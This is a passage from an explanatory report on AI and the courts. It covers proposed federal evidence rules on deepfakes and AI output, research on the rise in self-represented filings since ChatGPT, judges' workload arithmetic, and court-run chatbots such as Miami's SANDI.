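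Experts can't detect every fake, so they would mainly help by examining the original device, the metadata and the file's history. A judge could also consult the same expert repeatedly and learn what to look for. With so few reported challenges in federal courts, a small bank of experts might be enough for now, though nobody has a comparable count for state courts.

Cost is the harder problem. California judges can already appoint an expert, but in a civil case the parties normally share the fee in proportions the judge sets. If an expert charged $400 an hour and spent six hours on a phone video, an even split of the $2,400 bill would cost a tenant fighting an eviction $1,200. Low-income parties can ask the court to waive their share, but then the court or the university has to cover it. Yew's plan would therefore help self-represented litigants only if someone funded it, and neither press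 report says who would.

Under a test like the one in draft Rule 901(c), a self-represented litigant would need help at the first step, showing that there is reason to suspect a fake. An expert who arrived only after that would be too late for the people Yew was most worried about. A free consultation of perhaps half an hour, to decide whether a file deserves a full examination, would cost much less and deal with the weakest claims early.

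### AI output offered as proof

The committee's other draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone knows came from AI. A party might offer a program's finding that two faces match or that one artwork resembles another. If an expert witness relies on the program, Rule 702 already requires the expert to use reliable methods. That leaves a gap when the witness only "pressed the button" and can't explain how the system works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's more extreme example, that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

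The version the committee published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability test to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Of the 59 written comments, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Witnesses at a January hearing were skeptical too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

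Some critics saw no problem for the rule to solve. Testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) described a search that found no case where anyone had tried to offer a generative AI conclusion without an expert. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying AI evidence was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because the search was for generative AI, which doesn't include facial recognition.

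The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argued that the proposed rule would let in more unreliable testimony (WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026)). A rule that explains how to offer AI evidence without an expert might lead parties to skip the expert, the only person the other side can cross-examine.

The committee's redraft responds to much of this. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. Bellin would apply the hearsay rule, which generally bars secondhand statements. The committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible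 with an AI system. But an officer repeating ChatGPT's conclusion is much like someone repeating gossip, and Bellin's approach would at least let judges use a rule they already know.

### Where the federal rules stand

Neither draft is in force, and the committee has repeatedly chosen to wait. In 2025 it decided to hold the deepfake rule in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. That November, several judges wanted to know how often the problem arose before they proposed anything, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. This led to the survey. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) listed the deepfake rule as prepared but not approved. It then put off both drafts until the fall, a delay Overley (2026) called dramatic in *Judiciary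 Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*.

The October meeting doesn't seem to have settled the matter. Beforehand, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to ask whether the rules were necessary. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI.

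Shelving the deepfake rule would be close to the committee's original plan, which was to hold it ready until courts needed it. Shelving Rule 707, however, would leave a gap that both the committee and Bellin recognize, and judges would have to fill it case by case.

A rule held in reserve would still take years to come into force. Furman told members in May that the deepfake rule couldn't take effect before December 2028 even if they published it that summer. They didn't, so December 2029 now looks like the earliest realistic date. Federal evidence rules also don't bind state courts, although many states model their own on them. Furman thought deepfake disputes might arise more often in state courts, for example in family cases, so judges like Campos will probably face them before they have a federal rule to copy.

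## Will AI lighten the courts' load or add to it?

Klapper expects AI to add to the courts' load unless judges use it too. According to Saxena's account of his remarks, AI makes legal services cheaper, so people will bring more lawsuits, while the number of judges barely grows. Courts will then fall behind unless they get through each case faster. Klapper sells software for speeding up that work. Federal filing data support his forecast of more lawsuits better than they support his remedy of having judges use AI, and they don't cover state courts.

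### How much growth would cancel the savings?

Suppose AI cuts the time a judge spends on each case by a share s, and the number of cases grows by a share g. The judge's workload is then

(1 + g) × (1 − s)

times the old one. It stays the same when g = s ÷ (1 − s). If AI saves 20% of the time per case, the break-even growth is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25%. With 10% more cases, the judge's load is still 12% lighter than before. With 40% more, it is 12% heavier.

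The saving, s, must be measured after subtracting the time spent checking the AI's work. If AI saves 30% of the old time but checking takes 10% of the old time, s is 20%. AI also does little to shorten hearings. If a judge spends half the day in hearings and saves 20% of the other half, s is 10%, and 11% more cases would cancel the saving. In the Pakistani trial of a chatbot for judges, 6.3% more filings would have used up the estimated gain.

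The work per case may also grow. If it grows by a fraction h, the load becomes (1 + g) × (1 + h) × (1 − s) times its original level. With a 20% saving (s) and 15% more cases (g), the load falls by 8%. If each case also takes 15% more work (h), the load instead rises by about 6%.

### Are more people filing lawsuits?

If AI makes drafting easier, people may file claims themselves that they would otherwise have dropped or taken to a lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a person who can hire a lawyer, file alone or drop the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone filing alone does $3,000 worth of work and wins 20% of the time. Filing alone makes sense only for claims worth between $15,000 and $17,500. Smaller claims aren't worth the effort, and larger ones justify hiring a lawyer.

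If AI halves the drafting work, the range widens to between $7,500 and $21,250. People with claims of $7,500 to $15,000, who would otherwise have given up, now sue, which adds cases. People with claims of $17,500 to $21,250 would have sued anyway with a lawyer, and now do so without one.

The main evidence that this is happening comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). Shah and Levy, two doctoral students, studied about 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. (Federal fiscal years end on September 30.) From 2005 to 2022, an average of 23,210 cases a year involved a self-represented litigant. The number then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. These cases made up about 11% of filings for nearly two decades, then rose to 16.8%.

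Almost all of the increase came from people who chose to sue. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT.

Self-represented filings continued to grow in 2026, though it's unclear how fast. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 "so far in 2026 (as of May)". If that covers October through April, the full-year pace is about 50,000, or 21% more than in 2025. If it also includes all of May, the pace is about 44,000, or 6% more.

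Growth in total filings matters more to the load formula than growth in one kind of filing, and it depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting point | Growth in non-prisoner civil filings by 2025 | Time saving per case that would offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2005–2022 | 14% | 13% |
| 2019 | About 4% | About 4% |
| 2022 | 29% | 22% |

The top row uses Shah and Levy's counts. The others use the changes Zhang and colleagues report for 89 of the 94 federal districts. Filings were unusually low in 2022, so the bottom row exaggerates the trend. Compared with 2019, self-represented cases were up 62% and cases with lawyers on both sides were down 3%. Federal courts therefore have a moderately larger civil docket than before the pandemic, with many more people without lawyers.

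### Is AI the reason?

AI is probably a large part of the reason, but nobody has shown how many of the new cases would have been filed without it. The differences between types of case are consistent with AI being a cause. According to Zhang and colleagues, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% in 2010–2022 to 38% in 2025 in civil rights cases, where someone has to write out what happened, but only from 2.9% to 3.4% in intellectual property cases.

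They also compared other civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same district and year. Most prisoners presumably can't use ChatGPT, but they file in the same courts, so a new filing fee or a pandemic backlog should affect both groups. From 2022 to 2025, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. The gap was close to zero in 2023 and grew as more people used ChatGPT. The three researchers work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, but this result comes from public court records.

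The comparison can't rule out a cause that affects only people outside prison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests two: rising household debt, and the federal government's retreat in 2025 from suing on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination. Debt is the weaker explanation, since people who fall behind on payments usually become defendants, and the increase was among plaintiffs. The retreat fits the kinds of cases that grew and may have contributed to the jump in 2025. But the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

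Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis. That increase was nearly 13% over six years, compared with 86% over three years in the latest one. Georgetown Law reports a much larger earlier rise of 42% from 2008 to 2012, with the self-represented share reaching 14%. But in Zhang and colleagues' series, the share never exceeded 12.1% before 2024.

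The filings themselves offer more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, through a commercial AI detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The share of complaints it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that detectors make mistakes and that Pangram's published benchmark didn't include legal text. The results for the 800 older complaints largely resolve the worry about false alarms, because those complaints are legal text from before ChatGPT was in wide use, but they don't measure how much AI writing the detector misses.

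Lawyers wrote many of the 1,600 complaints, though Georgetown Law also describes them all as self-represented filings. The 18% therefore shows that AI text is common in federal complaints, but not how many self-represented litigants use AI.

Household spending on lawyers suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued. If they had mostly been people who could afford lawyers but chose to go without, spending should have fallen. Instead, spending in 2025 was 12% above its earlier trend, after adjusting for inflation. But this total covers all legal services, including wills and house purchases, so it is weak evidence about lawsuits.

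### Longer papers and more of them

Self-represented cases also produce more paperwork than they used to. Shah and Levy matched cases to 46 million docket entries (the filings, orders and notices that a court logs) in 54 districts with full records. Before AI, a self-represented case averaged 16.9 entries in its first 180 days. By spring 2025 the average had risen 38%, to 23.3. Because there were also more such cases, the total per court rose 158%. If a judge's work grew in proportion to the entries, AI would have to save 61% of the time spent on each of these cases to keep the judge's workload at its earlier level.

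Judges' workload probably didn't grow as much as the number of entries, since many entries are routine notices that a judge barely looks at. Cases with lawyers also averaged more entries, up from 18.2 to 22.5. Applying these averages to the national filing counts gives a rough increase of 43% in all entries. Self-represented litigants are the fastest-growing source of entries, but about two-thirds of the increase came from cases in which everyone had a lawyer.

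By December 2025, federal judges had begun to complain about self-represented litigants' use of AI. The Northwestern survey didn't ask about it, but several judges raised it in the written comments that Jaitley and colleagues published. One, who was somewhat optimistic about AI overall, said these litigants now regularly use it to produce "lengthy pleadings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous", multiplying the work for judges and law clerks. Another expected aggressive litigants to use AI to churn out motions that judges would have to address, and said the internet had had the same effect on a smaller scale. The same judge also worried that honest litigants may not realize that a brief that looks good to them is "egregiously wrong about the law".

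A weak filing takes longer to reject when it is polished. A judge can often see within a page that a rambling handwritten complaint has no legal basis, but when a complaint is well organized and has 30 citations, someone has to check whether the cases exist and support the argument. In dismissing one self-represented suit, Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote that a litigant can't "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them, Law360 Pulse reported.

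*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) gives the judges' impression some support. It studied 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants in civil rights and other cases under federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson, who directs an AI lab at the University of Miami's law school, scored each complaint on three signs of AI writing: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

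| Complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, without a court form | High AI score | Lower AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 of the high-scoring cases had a clear judgment. The gap in dismissals may be partly due to timing. High-scoring complaints are more recent on average, so fewer of them have had time to finish, and the cases that finish fastest are often dismissals.

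Shah and Levy avoided this problem by comparing only cases that ended within 180 days. They found little change in outcomes, with judges dismissing about 60% of such cases before AI and 63% since. The two studies are compatible, because a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher for 14% of complaints would raise the overall rate by only about one point.

### Do courts need AI to keep up?

Courts have kept up so far. The share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about the same as it was from 2015 to 2019. But Shah and Levy's data can't show whether judges are working longer hours or giving each case less attention.

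Judges are hard to add, as Klapper says, but courts have other ways to handle more cases. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or to special procedures that sort them early. Courts could also enforce page limits, which would directly reduce h in the formula. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson recommends training staff and evaluating AI tools carefully, and points out that litigants can adopt a chatbot at once while courts have to deal with procurement and ethics rules. This delay is a good reason to start testing early, but it doesn't show that any particular product saves time.

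The interim federal guidance of July 2025 lets judges use AI as long as they don't delegate decisions to it. Shah and Levy are also mistaken that federal policy prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. Such a ban would rule out much of the saving.

Some judges in the Northwestern survey wanted AI for much simpler tasks than drafting. Two said it would be a great help in deciphering or transcribing handwritten filings from people without lawyers. Another was considering using it to check whether the cases cited in a filing are real. Mistakes in either task are fairly easy to catch, because people can check the AI's output against the original page or a case database.

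### People who couldn't get to court before

A heavier docket can mean that courts are reaching people they used to exclude. The organizers asked the panel whether AI can "genuinely expand access to justice", according to Stanford Law School. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, sued four universities that had rejected his son, alleging racial discrimination. He told Law360 Pulse that he had first contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations. None would take the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. In August 2026 he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Without AI, a judge might never have considered his claim, though he may still lose.

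People like Zhong rarely win. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. But some settle. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by spring 2025. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Whether the result is good overall depends on what the settlements were worth, which the data don't show, and on how much work the dismissed cases caused for judges and defendants.

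The new access also doesn't seem to go mainly to the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their filing fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release. Serial litigants aren't the main users either. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the high-scoring complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints.

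Shah and Levy expect the increase to be larger in state courts because filing is cheaper and the rules are simpler there. But Zhang and colleagues found no rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers can't appear and the claim is a one-page form, so AI saves little drafting work.

AI may matter more to state court defendants, many of whom now lose debt cases because they never respond. Suppose 70 of 100 debt cases end by default and take the judge two minutes each, while the other 30 take 20 minutes each. If a chatbot helps ten more defendants respond, the judge's time rises from 740 minutes to 920, or 24%, without any new cases. In Klapper's argument, this extra time is only a burden, but a court does its job better when it hears both sides.

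### Chatbots that courts run themselves

The Florida chatbot that Yew mentioned was probably SANDI, which the state trial court in Miami put on its website in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. It accepts typed and spoken questions in English and Spanish and directs people to forms, hearing links and case information. Sigler writes in *SANDI* that it also translates legal terms, so someone who asks about "divorce" reaches the page on "dissolution of marriage". It doesn't write legal arguments, so it can do less than ChatGPT but has far fewer chances to invent law.

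SANDI had 3,545 users in its first month and 4,961 in January 2023. Requests for a live chat with the family court's self-help staff fell from about 950 a month to about 55. This saved a lot of staff time if the chatbot answered people's questions, but some people may have given up before reaching a person. Sigler, who runs the Miami court's public relations, gives no figures on whether users filed the right form, turned up for their hearing or got a better result. The numbers are also more than three years old.

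Philadelphia's Municipal Court has introduced two similar assistants, one for landlord and tenant cases and one for consumer debt, according to *NCSC partners with Philadelphia municipal court on digital assistants*. Both offer step-by-step guidance in plain language. These are the cases in which people most often face an opponent with a lawyer, so the assistants could help more than a general website guide. No usage or outcome figures seem to be public.

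Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of AI help for self-represented litigants in US courts by early December 2026. According to Georgetown Law's response to Shah and Levy, there is little evidence that legal technology of any kind helps the people it is meant for. Quinten Steenhuis of Suffolk Law School, quoted in Lawyer Ex Machina's *Can AI Do This Newsletter?* (2026), argues that it is still "morally wrong to withhold carefully tested AI tools" from people whose alternative is ChatGPT or nothing. He has a point about the alternative, since people are using ChatGPT anyway, but careful testing has to involve more than counting visits.

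Better measures than speed alone would be how many defendants respond in time, how many filings the clerk sends back, and how often a case ends with a decision on the facts. A default judgment against someone who never understood the summons is one of the fastest results a court can produce. For tenants, a court could also check whether they are still housed six months later. Public trust matters too. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, argues in Law360's *How Courts Can Use Generative AI To Help Pro Se Litigants* that people would have more confidence in courts if the courts themselves provided useful help.

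A court could measure most of this cheaply by printing the chatbot's address on a random half of its eviction summonses and comparing the two groups. It could also record how much time the judge spends on each case to learn whether better access increased the court's workload.
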